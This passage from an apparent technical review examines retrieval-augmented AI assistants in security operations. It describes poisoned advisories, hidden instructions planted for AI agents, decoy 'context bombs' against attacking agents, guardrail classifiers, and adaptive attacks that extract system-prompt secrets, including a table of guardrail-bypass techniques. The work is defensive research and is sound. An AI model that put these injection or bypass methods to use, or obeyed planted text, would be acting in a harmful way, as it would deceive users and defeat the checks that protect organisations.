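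The large gains should be discounted somewhat because the vector search was unusually weak. It supplied only three 200-character chunks, or roughly 100 words in total. Each test used 15 reports averaging 137 words, so the whole collection came to about 2,000 words and would have fitted easily into one prompt. Hamzić and colleagues also generated most of the questions from the queries used to build the graph, which guaranteed that the graph covered their subject matter. Simple lookups gained more than questions about several relationships in all three designs, which suggests that following links was not the main advantage.

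The analyst-style questions are a better test of how a graph handles unexpected needs, because they came from an Australian government threat report and often involved concepts that the graph had no category for. Both graph-only designs did worse than vector search on these questions, while the hybrid, which could fall back on text, did slightly better.

### How graph queries fail

The worst failures occurred when the graph had no field for the requested fact. One question was about the exact version of a file-transfer product that was vulnerable to a particular CVE. The reports did not give this version. The graph-only system tried other field names for 39 minutes and then returned nothing. Vector search produced an invented version number in 1.3 seconds, and the hybrid system correctly declined to answer after 18.7 seconds.

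A small error can make the graph-only system search for minutes and return nothing, even when the answer exists. When asked which flaw an attacker had exploited in Internet Explorer, it used the wrong name for a relationship and returned an empty answer after 12 minutes. The system with a repair step corrected the name and gave the right CVE in about five seconds. In one analysis of response times, 70% of the graph-only answers that took more than five minutes were failures. A time limit that ends the search and reports insufficient information would therefore lose few good answers.

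It is less clear how often the systems recognised unanswerable questions. By one count, the hybrid system correctly refused 76% of them, the graph-only system 44%, and the vector and repair systems none. If the last two never refused, nearly all their answers to these questions should have been unsupported, yet the judging model found unsupported content in only 10% of the vector system's answers and 4% of the repair system's. The examples are a good argument for hybrid search, but these refusal rates are too inconsistent to rely on.

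### When a graph or an agent is worth the cost

Tests outside security suggest that graphs improve answers modestly but raise costs considerably. Zhang and colleagues compared EffiRAG with a cheaper combination of keyword and vector search on 120 questions that should favour a graph because they required information from several documents. A judging model rated EffiRAG's answer better on 43 questions and the cheaper system's better on 21, and rated neither consistently better on the other 56. EffiRAG cost $0.41 in total, compared with $0.145 for the cheaper system. Building the graph with simpler software instead of a language model reduced EffiRAG's cost by 45%, and the judging model still rated neither answer consistently better on 50 questions.

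Graphs can also make answers worse. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) cites earlier work in which graph retrieval was 13.4% less accurate than ordinary retrieval on a set of mostly simple factual questions. The drop was larger on time-sensitive questions, which is a particular concern for security. Graph retrieval improved multi-step reasoning by 4.5% but took 2.3 times as long. One reason for the worse answers is that graph retrieval returns more irrelevant material. In tests reported by *LinearRAG* (2025), graph systems found somewhat more of the necessary evidence, but only 37% to 55% of what they retrieved was relevant, compared with 63% for ordinary retrieval.

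A graph may still help with tasks other than answering questions. Kabra and colleagues had a model write plans for detecting the attacks described in threat reports. Attackers can replace indicators such as addresses and file hashes within days, but changing how they work may take months, so plans based on behaviour last longer. For one report, all the detections in the graph-based plan would still work after the attackers replaced every listed indicator, while only 29% of those in the plan based on vector search would. Plans for nine reports showed a similar tendency, but a small language model graded them, and the wording of the prompt mattered almost as much as the type of search.

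For most investigations, starting with fixed log queries and exact lookups takes the least work. Agentic search becomes useful when an analyst needs the result of one query to choose the next. A graph is easier to justify when analysts will ask about the same kinds of links in many investigations, because the work of building it is spread across them. A team that uses a graph should also keep a text search, since analysts will ask about things nobody thought to include in the graph.

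## False facts and hidden instructions in security data

Every search described so far adds text to the model's prompt, and in security work an attacker may have written some of that text. An attacker can write emails, malicious code and web pages, and also part of an organisation's logs, because a web server records the address each visitor requests and the name the visitor's software sends to identify itself. When an employee reports a suspicious email, its text may be copied into a ticket, where it can look like something a colleague wrote. A security assistant has to read suspicious material that other assistants can avoid.

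Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* links the growing risk to automation. As organisations move security work from people to agents, attackers can target the model's reasoning as well as the software. Agents that probe other people's servers for weaknesses are also exposed. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found that a hostile server can hide instructions in its replies to these agents. All 14 variants of the attack succeeded, and an attacker could take control of the tester's machine.

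### A false fact or a hidden instruction

A false fact misleads the model while it does the task its developer intended, as in the earlier example of a fake report that assigns an attacker's domain to a software supplier. A hidden instruction changes the task. For example, an instruction to close an alert about the domain could have the same result as the fake report without making any claim about the domain.

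False facts and hidden instructions need different defences. Injection detectors, which the next section covers, look for text meant to direct the model, and a false report need not contain any. Telling the model to treat documents only as evidence doesn't stop it from accepting false facts either. The models in Qian's test were using false reports as evidence when they accepted invented CVEs. Comparing sources can expose a false claim, but it doesn't help with a command that contains no claim to compare.

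Some agents save notes for later tasks, so a hidden instruction can also create a false fact that outlasts it. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page causes an agent to store a false "fact" and rely on it weeks later in unrelated tasks. By then the page may have disappeared, leaving only the agent's note.

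### How a false advisory reaches the answer

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions that a poisoned document must meet. It must resemble the question closely enough for the search to return it. Once in the prompt, it must be misleading enough to override what the model learned in training and produce the answer the attacker wants.

In the earlier example, a workstation contacted a four-day-old domain, here called billing-sync.example. The attacker could publish a false advisory on a blog that the SOC's system collects automatically. The advisory describes the domain as a new update service for accounting software and dismisses alerts about it as false alarms. It reads like any other advisory and contains no instructions to a model.

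The search will probably return the attacker's advisory. The attacker doesn't have to guess the question, because an alert about the domain leads to a search for the domain. Exact matching, which corrected many of the retrieval failures described earlier, helps the attacker here, and the search can't return a genuine report because nobody has written one yet.

The model's answer is also fairly easy to influence, because the model has no prior knowledge of such a new domain. The registration date and the script from the email attachment are still evidence of an attack, so a model that weighs them properly could escalate the alert despite the advisory.

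Attacks have also worked on well-known subjects, which should be harder to poison because true documents compete for a place in the results and the model may answer correctly without retrieval. Xu and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack that had a 97% success rate on a set of general questions after planting five passages for each one. The attacker in that test knew every question in advance and could write to the document store.

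Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 describe attacks meant to influence answers to unknown future questions or to extract records the attacker has not identified in advance. Only two of the 56 defence papers address these broader attacks, and both deal with protecting private data rather than the accuracy of answers.

### Checking documents before they enter the store

A system can stop a false document as early as ingestion, when it collects the document. A provenance check establishes who published a document and whether anyone has altered it, for example by verifying a digital signature. A reputation score can then give a government catalogue more weight than an unknown blog. Either measure might have kept the false advisory out or marked it as weak evidence.

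A strict reputation filter slows access to news, because a little-known researcher may be the first to describe an attack and the filter would delay or reject that report. Someone also has to maintain the reputation scores. Provenance doesn't establish that a report is true, since an honest publisher can make a mistake, and an attacker who breaks into a trusted publisher's website benefits from its reputation.

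Xu and colleagues found only four defence papers that focus on this stage, compared with 42 attack papers that start with poisoning. Two of the four describe ways to trace a bad answer back to the passages that caused it, which helps people remove poisoned documents afterwards but doesn't keep them out.

### Controlling access to the store

Restricting write access makes it harder for an intruder to plant a document directly, and a log of changes helps a team remove everything that came from a bad source. Restricting read access protects confidential reports. A system that searches a graph needs to check permissions at every step, because a record that a user may read can link to one that the user may not read.

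Nineteen of the defence papers in the survey mainly concern access and confidentiality, and most of them protect against people reading or inferring private data. They do little to keep false information out. Xu and colleagues note that these controls commonly reduce speed, usefulness or search quality. The controls also fail to block the false advisory, because it arrives through a feed that is allowed to add documents.

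### Comparing sources during retrieval

Cross-checking at retrieval favours claims that several sources support. Some systems look for a consistent majority among the retrieved passages, and others give more weight to credible sources. Diversity rules limit how many results can come from one source, so that an attacker can't fill the prompt with copies of the same claim. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026) identifies the packing of evidence into the prompt as an underexplored weak point, since prompt length is limited and planted text can push out true evidence.

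Many of these methods assume that false documents are a minority or look unusual. However, a well-written forgery may look normal, and ten websites that repeat one false report can look like ten independent sources. The first true report of a new attack also has no support from other documents, so a system that rejects every uncorroborated report would discard some of its most valuable warnings. With only one document about billing-sync.example, the application has no majority to compare it against and should tell the analyst that it has a single unconfirmed source.

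RobustRAG processes each passage separately and then combines the results, which limits the influence of any one passage. If the number of false passages stays below a set limit, it can guarantee correct answers to some questions. The 2024 RobustRAG paper reports guarantees for 69–71% of questions in a multiple-choice test and 31–38% in an open-answer version. Reading passages separately requires more model calls and may make it harder to connect facts from different records, which is often the main work of an investigation.

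### Checking the answer's citations

Checking that the cited passage supports the answer catches claims the model invented, but it would miss the false advisory, which does support the claim that the domain is safe. The check is more useful if it also gives the analyst the publisher, the date and any independent source that supports the claim, though this takes extra model calls or analyst time. The RAGShield system compares numerical claims across sources and over time, which could expose an altered severity score but not a false statement about who owns a domain.

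It is hard to say which defence works best. Xu and colleagues found that few studies tested attackers who knew about the defence, with RobustRAG and RAGShield among the exceptions. The studies also differ in how much access attackers have and how many documents they can plant, so their success rates can't be ranked.

### RAG-H, a layered defence for SOCs

*RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) combines defences from several stages in a system designed for a SOC. At ingestion, the system checks signatures, required fields, dates and the format of indicators, and looks for injected instructions. It uses the results and the source's reputation to give each document a trust score. It keeps documents with a low score out of the store and admits those with a medium score under a "low confidence" label.

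For each question, RAG-H shortlists documents by embedding similarity and then reorders them by credibility. It calculates credibility from a graph linking documents that support each other, for example through citations or shared indicators. Support from a credible document counts for more than support from an isolated one. Sources also gain or lose reputation when analysts confirm or reject their evidence.

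Before the model reads the selected documents, fixed rules delete lines that resemble instructions. RAG-H then combines the trust signals into an overall score. If the score is too low or the system has detected a contradiction, it blocks automatic action and sends the case to an analyst. Isolating a machine or blocking an address always requires approval.

Ceraku tested RAG-H on 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, with 100 automatically generated questions. The documents came from MITRE and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. RAG-H and an ordinary RAG system each retrieved five documents per question, and GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. The median share of poisoned documents among those retrieved was about 0.6 with the ordinary system, twice their share of the collection, and about 0.4 with RAG-H.

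That is a modest improvement, since two false documents could still mislead the model. RAG-H was also less accurate than the ordinary system on both the clean and the poisoned collection, and poisoning reduced its accuracy more. Ceraku attributes this to deliberate abstention, which the scoring counted as a wrong answer. RAG-H was faster overall, mainly because refusals take less time to generate than full answers. Abstaining may well be safer, but a system could avoid every false claim by refusing every question, so a better test would count false answers and refusals separately.

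Ceraku presents the Poison Impact Rate as the main measure of success, but the experiments measure how much poison the search returned, not how often it changed an answer. The paper also ranks the layers by contribution, although the experiments compare only the complete system with the ordinary one. Some of the line-deletion rules came from studying poisoned documents, so they may work less well on new wording. They could also remove evidence from a genuine report that quotes an injection attack.

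Ceraku calls the study a controlled proof of concept and acknowledges that the collection was small, the analyst feedback was simulated and no attacker adapted to the defence. The study's most useful idea is probably to consider doubts about a document when deciding what the system may do. The measurements are too limited to show how well RAG-H would protect a working SOC.

### Documented attacks and criminal interest

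Some attackers have already put text in malware to interfere with AI security tools. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) cites two examples reported by other security companies. In 2025, Check Point described malware containing a message to AI tools that the program was harmless. Socket found malicious software packages with text designed to trigger a model's safety refusals, which could stop an AI tool from analysing the package.

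Other cases involve fraud. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes a scam page that the security research group Unit 42 found. The page contained hidden text meant to get AI ad reviewers to approve it. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into paying cryptocurrency.

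Criminals also sell tools for this purpose. Proofpoint found advertisements on underground forums for software that creates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. One PDF had no detections on VirusTotal because it contained nothing malicious apart from the instruction, so a SOC that relied on that lookup would have seen a clean result. A calendar invitation can reach an assistant even if the recipient never accepts it, because some calendars add invitations automatically.

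These advertisements are evidence of interest, but they don't show that any attack succeeded. Proofpoint had not seen hidden instructions in emails used regularly or on a large scale, and was unsure whether an agent would process the text in the PDF as intended. Its researchers suspect that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. None of these cases involved a false report planted in a SOC's document store, so the evidence for that attack still comes mainly from research.

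### Using deceptive text against attacking agents

An AI agent that breaks into a network has the same weakness, because the defender controls much of the text it reads there. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposes misdirection to hide valuable systems, decoy credentials to expose agents, and loops to trap them.

Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders, tested a simpler method in July 2026. It placed a short text on a sensitive subject inside a decoy secret, so that an attacking model would trigger its own safeguards and stop. Across 152 runs with five models, the share of runs in which the model gained full administrator access fell from 57% to 5%. The method works only if the model or its provider refuses to continue, and Tracebit had not tested models with their safeguards removed. A defender's own agent could also stop if it read the decoy.

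In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reported a broader test with seven models and 773 completed runs. Each agent began with limited access to a simulated company's account on Amazon's cloud service and had up to two hours. It could pursue nine objectives that involved reading protected data, running code or gaining more privileges. The baseline environment contained ordinary decoys that raised an alert when touched. Tracebit then added nine deceptive techniques, separately and together, including a false security report, encrypted files that took time to crack, and a deliberately slow recovery service.

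| Measure | Ordinary decoys only | All nine techniques added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Average objectives reached per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
| Runs that reached an objective within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Model cost per objective, six models | $1.33 | $31.10 |

Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reported that the techniques cut attack success by up to 91%. That figure is the fall in the average number of objectives achieved per run. The share of runs that achieved any objective fell by 81%, from 99% to 19%. This is the better measure for a defender, since a single objective could be enough to cause serious harm. The 23-fold increase in cost is an increase in cost per objective achieved. The average cost of a run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on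 the model, and the rest of the increase came from dividing that cost by far fewer objectives.

The false security report described real targets as decoys, so it worked mainly through a false fact. By itself, it cut the number of runs that reached an objective from 39 of 40 to 2 of 40 across GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Some agents treated the report as true and stopped early, leaving the real weaknesses untouched.

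Other techniques only delayed the attack. Encrypted files raised the average time the model GLM took to reach its first objective from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes, but it still reached one in all ten runs. A delay is useful if an alert has already gone out and someone can respond in time.

### What could weaken the method

With all nine techniques in place, the four models misled by the false security report reached no objectives in 40 runs. GLM still succeeded in two of ten runs, Anthropic's Opus in three and OpenAI's Astra in eight. The deception slowed Astra down, from an average of 9 minutes to 81, and more than halved the objectives it reached per run. But *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, a fuller version of Tracebit's report, adds that Astra reached objectives sooner when it had the false security report. One possible reason is that a sceptical agent can still use a list of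 real targets labelled as decoys to find those targets.

Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects future models to learn about these techniques from published research. It also notes that attackers can run several attempts in parallel, which makes a delay less useful. The tests used one simulated environment, with about ten runs for each combination of model and technique. The results exclude refusals, blocks by the model's provider and technical failures, to avoid crediting the decoys for runs that failed for other reasons. The success rates therefore describe only the remaining runs.

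Deception is difficult to measure. In a November 2026 account of building the test range, Tracebit describes agents that recognised the fake cloud environment and completed attacks that the scoring software missed. An agent that suspects a test may behave differently in a real company.

It is also unclear whether attackers who expect decoys will do better. rud.is (2026) discusses an earlier Tracebit study in which telling an AI attacker that decoys might be present sharply reduced its success. A different study had conflicting results, but it gave each model a single prompt, without tools or memory, so it may not show how an agent behaves during a long attack. If the Tracebit result holds up, a warning about decoys could be a useful defence, because the agent may then avoid real targets as well as decoys.

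Defenders also have to protect their own staff and software from the deception. If a SOC's retrieval system indexes the false security report, the SOC has poisoned its own knowledge base, and its assistant may dismiss an attack on a real server as activity on a decoy. Teams that use these techniques should exclude decoy documents from their search index and keep a protected list of them for analysts to check.

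## Instructions, classifiers and rules used as guardrails

Checks on incoming documents block only some hostile text, so builders also add guardrails around the model. They can put protective instructions in the prompt, screen text with classifiers, have a second model judge it, or write fixed rules in ordinary code.

### Comparing guardrails

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort guardrails against jailbreaks along six axes.

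| Axis | Options |
|---|---|
| Stage | Before the model reads the input, while it processes the input, or after it answers |
| Technique | Fixed rules, a trained classifier or statistical test, or a language model |
| Granularity | Single words, a whole message or a whole conversation |
| Reactiveness | Static guardrails only inspect text; dynamic ones alter it, for example by paraphrasing, to disrupt an attack |
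| Applicability | Works with any model, or needs access to the model's internal workings |
| Explainability | Gives a reason, or only a verdict |

The fifth axis rules out some options. A team that uses a commercial model over the internet can't inspect the model's internal workings, so it can check only the inputs and outputs.

Wang and colleagues judged guardrails by how many attacks still succeed, how much delay and memory they add, and how often they block harmless requests. No guardrail did best on all three in their tests, which used small models from 2023 and 2024. Without a guardrail, jailbreaks against Llama-3-8B succeeded 23.7% of the time on average. GuardReasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, lowered this rate the most, to 13.5%, but it also used the most memory and added one of the longest delays. One version of another guardrail, SelfDefend,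 added very little delay but blocked 22% of a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

### Protective instructions and marked-off text

A protective instruction is a rule in the system prompt, such as never to reveal passwords or follow commands found in a log. Builders also put untrusted text between delimiters, such as a pair of tags, and tell the model to treat everything inside as data. Spotlighting changes the untrusted text itself, for example by encoding it or adding a marker between words, so that the model can recognise it at any point. A "sandwich" repeats the security rules after the untrusted text.

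These measures use a few extra tokens and work with any model, but the model under attack also has to enforce them. Ye and colleagues found that text that sounds like a command can override its markers. Instructions are still worth including because they can prevent many careless disclosures, but they are a poor choice as the only protection for anything valuable.

### Input and output classifiers

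A classifier scores a piece of text, and the application blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold. An input classifier can check the user's request, a retrieved document or a tool result. An output classifier checks the model's answer, often together with the request.

Small classifiers are fast. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median delay of 14 or 33 milliseconds, depending on how the model was run. Output checks take longer because they must wait for the answer, but they have more context. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a guard model called WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of harmless prompts that looked harmful when it was given only the prompt, and less than 5% when it was also given the answer.

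The more serious problem is that detectors can block harmless work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 prompt injection detectors on the text that agents actually read, such as calendar entries and database records. One detector, PIGuard, gave the harmless tool result "Password updated." the highest possible attack score. At its default threshold, it would have stopped 60% of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a simulation of office, travel and banking work.

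The table shows the share of attacks caught when Liu set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless text. τ-bench simulates customer service, and BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers about code.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82% | 100% | 38% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69% | 58% | 10% |
| Prismor | 72% | 15% | 4% |
| Sheltron | 20% | 95% | 57% |
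| PIGuard | 2% | 53% | 95% |

PIGuard scored best on BIPIA but missed almost every attack in AgentDojo. Its published training data includes 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. These did not include the exact attacks in Liu's main test, but those attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text. Horizon-Labs shared no data with the benchmarks in Liu's audit, but it had been trained on structured tool results with hidden instructions. The form of the training text seems to matter more than whether a detector has seen a particular attack.

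False blocks also add up over an investigation. If an agent reads 30 tool results and a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking each one, 26% of investigations will lose at least one result.

Security teams probably face higher rates than that, because much of their ordinary text is about attacks. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that had an F1 of 0.988 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects, drawn from public collections. No threshold allowed any of the three detectors they trained to keep an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of these prompts. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on text like those examples, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained.

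Prompt Guard 2 appears in both studies. It flagged less than 1% of the harmless tool results in Liu's tests but 15% of Shire and Kim's full set of harmless security-related prompts. Neither set closely resembles a SOC's daily traffic, so a team should test a detector on its own closed tickets and threat reports before letting it block anything.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that checks text, usually alongside the user's request, for problems such as an attempt to make the assistant do something the user didn't ask for. Unlike most small classifiers, it can take the task into account. It can also explain its verdict, and a builder can change its policy by editing a prompt. However, every check requires running a much larger model.

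Liu tested two judges, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the two agent simulations, fewer than the best small detector did. The question they were given probably limited them because it asked about actions. On BIPIA, one judge caught 69% of one group of code attacks but only 1% of the attacks meant to change how the assistant answered the user's own request. Liu tried only one wording, so the judges might catch more attacks with a broader question, perhaps with more false alarms.

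A language model used as a judge also reads the attacker's text, which can mislead it. Wang and colleagues gave 203 prompt injections to five language-model guardrails designed to stop jailbreaks. None of the injections made a guardrail abandon its task, but the guardrails let through 51% to 91% of them.

### Retrieved documents can change the verdict

Harmless text can also mislead a guardrail. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models as guardrails: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Each model classified 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then with five related Wikipedia passages attached, as in a retrieval system. The requests were equally harmful both times, so the verdicts should not have changed.

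Adding the passages changed the verdict for an average of 10.9% of requests, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. Of these changes, 72% turned a correct "unsafe" into a wrong "safe". When the models judged answers instead of requests, adding the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. She et al. checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% made a correct verdict wrong.

A single passage caused most of the effect, and random passages also changed verdicts. For harmless requests, most of the changed input verdicts went from "unsafe" to "safe", which was correct. Encyclopaedia text therefore seems to push verdicts towards "safe". Threat reports might push them towards "unsafe", since they are full of attack vocabulary, but the study did not test this.

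Two simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning reduced the larger gpt-oss model's verdict changes by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the models to ignore retrieved documents reduced changes in several cases, but for four of the five models it increased the share of changed request verdicts that were harmful.

The design of the experiment suggests that it is better to keep the documents out of the guardrail's input. An application can check the analyst's request before adding any documents, and later check the answer against the request alone. It still needs a separate check of each document for hidden instructions.

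### Fixed rules in code

A rule in code applies an exact test to text. It might search for a pattern, compare the output with a list of permitted values, or reject an answer that contains a known password. Such rules run almost instantly, give the same result every time and are easy to explain, and instructions in the text cannot override them.

Rules are poor at detecting an attacker's intention. For comparison, Shire and Kim included a simple detector based on keywords and patterns. It caught 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test data but flagged 23% of the harmless security-related prompts. Attackers can avoid the listed phrases, and harmless text such as a threat report may quote them.

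They work much better on a closed set of forbidden strings, as *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) showed. The researchers put three secrets in a system prompt and tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, was both the target and the attacker. In each round the attacker wrote ten prompts, studied the replies and used the most successful attempts to write the next ten.

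The team scored each reply from 0 to 1. Each leaked secret added 0.30, the assistant's name added 0.10, and any run of at least seven words from the system prompt added 0.05. The table shows when each defence reached a score of 0.9, which usually means all three secrets leaked.

| Defence | Score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Input checks (patterns, then a model as classifier) | Round 39 |
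| Security rules in the system prompt | Round 49 |
| User input between delimiters | Round 84 |
| System prompt given explicit priority over the user | Round 247 |
| Sandwich | Round 277 |
| Output filter | Not in 500 rounds |
| All of the above defences | Not in 500 rounds |
| All except the output filter | Not in 500 rounds (highest score 0.10) |

The output filter was code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. The team tested it in six runs of 500 rounds each, three with the filter alone and three with the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

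Deep and colleagues conclude that application code must enforce security boundaries, because every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. That is sound advice, but the filter's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring software, like the filter, searched for exact text from the system prompt. Both would have missed a secret that the model had paraphrased or encoded, as the team acknowledges. The team also didn't measure how often the filter blocked ordinary answers. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

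In the last row of the table, the combined defences without the output filter leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the score of 0.10 is too low for any complete secret to have leaked. Measures that had each failed separately therefore protected the secrets when combined. One run against one attacker is not enough to rely on, but it suggests that the weaker measures are worth having.

### Why secrets suit a filter and open-ended harms do not

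The filter needs to check only a short list, because the builder knows the exact secrets in advance. It should rarely block anything useful, since ordinary answers don't need to contain them. For a SOC, the list might include the password to its log system and the keys to its threat-intelligence services. A model can't leak secrets it never receives, so it is safer still to keep them out of the prompt and let a separate program use them.

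Most harms cannot be prevented with a list of forbidden strings. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email makes a triage assistant close an alert about a real attack. "Close" is also the right answer for most alerts, so a filter that checks only the answer cannot distinguish the two cases. A list also cannot cover every way to write malware or give bad advice on containing an attack, since the same advice may be right for one incident and wrong for another. For these harms, builders have to rely on fallible judgement or limit what the assistant can do with its answer.

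### What a second filter adds

Since every classifier misses some attacks, builders often use several. Suppose filter A misses 10% of attacks, filter B misses 20%, and the application blocks anything that either one flags. An attack gets through only if both miss it:

share missed by both = share missed by A × share of those that B also misses

Suppose filter A misses 10% of attacks and filter B misses 20%. If their errors are independent, B misses 20% of the attacks that A missed, and the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2%. If B misses every attack that A misses, the rate stays at 10% and B adds no protection. If B misses half of them, the rate is 5%. A team can't tell which case applies from the individual miss rates, so it has to run both filters on the same attacks and count the attacks that both miss.

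The rate of false blocks varies much less than the benefit. Suppose A wrongly blocks 1% of harmless inputs and B wrongly blocks 2%. If the errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98%, or about 3%. If the errors overlap completely, the rate is still 2%. Adding a second filter therefore never reduces the number of false blocks, but its benefit can range from large to none.

The results from Wang and colleagues show how two defences can miss the same attacks. On average, 23.7% of jailbreaks succeeded against Llama-3-8B alone, and GuardReasoner, checking only the prompts, missed 28.0%. If these errors were independent, 6.6% of jailbreaks would get past both defences, but the measured rate was 13.5%. Most of the difference comes from one of the nine attacks, X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several messages. It succeeded 91% of the time against the model alone and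 92% with the guardrail. The two defences complemented each other quite well on the other eight attacks, where the measured rate was 3.7% and independent errors would give 3.0%.

Guardrails are likely to share weaknesses because developers train many classifiers on similar data, and a judge may come from the same family as the model it protects. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites earlier research on combined classifiers in which an attacker who targets a property they share can defeat all of them with the effort needed to defeat one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a related result on programs written by different language models, in which a majority vote of five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Two filters of different kinds, such as a classifier for hidden instructions and an exact match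 for secrets, are therefore likely to add more protection than two similar classifiers.

The order of the checks also matters. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which rules that need little compute run first and a small model classifies only the inputs they leave undecided. This saves time, but if the rules classify an attack as safe with high confidence, the model never checks it. The calculation above applies only when both filters check every input.

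### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

A real attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from the replies should do better. In the test by Deep and colleagues, the sandwich defence leaked only a fragment of its instructions in 25 rounds, but it had leaked the secrets by round 277.

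Test sets also tend to resemble the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers that read a model's internal signals, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. The usual method trains and tests on different examples from the same collections. It gave an AUC 8 to 16.5 points higher than a stricter method that holds back one whole collection for the test. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 50 points is no better than chance.

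In October 2025, researchers bypassed 12 recent defences by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

The main classes of bypass call for different responses:

| Class | How it works in general | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Presents a forbidden request as a legitimate task or an order from someone in authority | Enforce limits outside the model |
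| Disguise | Changes the spelling, encoding or language so that the guardrail no longer recognises the text | Convert text to a standard form before checking it |
| Splitting | Spreads a request over several messages | Check the whole conversation |
| Dilution | Surrounds an instruction with a large amount of ordinary text | Check short passages separately |
| Imitation | Makes untrusted data look like a trusted instruction | Have software track where each text came from |
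| Indirect disclosure | Reveals a secret through paraphrase or through differences in the model's refusals | Keep the secret out of the prompt |

Shire and Kim's detectors caught 97% to 99% of attacks with disguised characters, but they had been trained on the same kinds of disguise. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Llama-3-8B, X-Teaming succeeded at least 95% of the time against each of the three guardrails that check the whole conversation.

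### More training attacks do not guarantee a safer agent

Developers can also train the agent itself by running an automated attacker against it, collecting the successful injections, and training the agent to ignore them while finishing the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better attacker produces a better-defended agent by running two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small open-weight model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks.

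| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks in which an attack succeeded | 33% | 69% |
| Successful injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Highest success rate of new attacks after training | 27.5% | 47.5% |

The agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack than the one trained on the smaller. This doesn't mean that training made the agent worse than no training, because the final test used 40 tasks in which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

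According to the news report, the test was also small, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. He and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in three of four combinations of model and training method. Apart from the 19 against 11 result, however, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, including the one that went the other way. The study is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but weak evidence that it usually makes the agent less safe.

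The likely explanation is that once an attack tool finds a method that works, it earns its reward by reusing that method on other tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so a rephrased version of the same trick can count as new. The agent may then learn to resist a few tricks very well but remain vulnerable to others.

PIPETTE, the team's own system, groups successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new one. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 attempts succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 tasks, across three models. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before training. Standard training sometimes made agents much worse at ordinary tasks. One version of Llama-3.1-8B that learned by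 copying recorded examples completed 15% of them, down from 40%, so an agent can become harder to hijack partly because it is less able to do its job.

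## Limits on actions enforced outside the model

Filters and training stop some hidden instructions from reaching a model or changing its behaviour, but not all. Another approach assumes that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model, and limits what the model can do when that happens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to security ideas from the 1970s.

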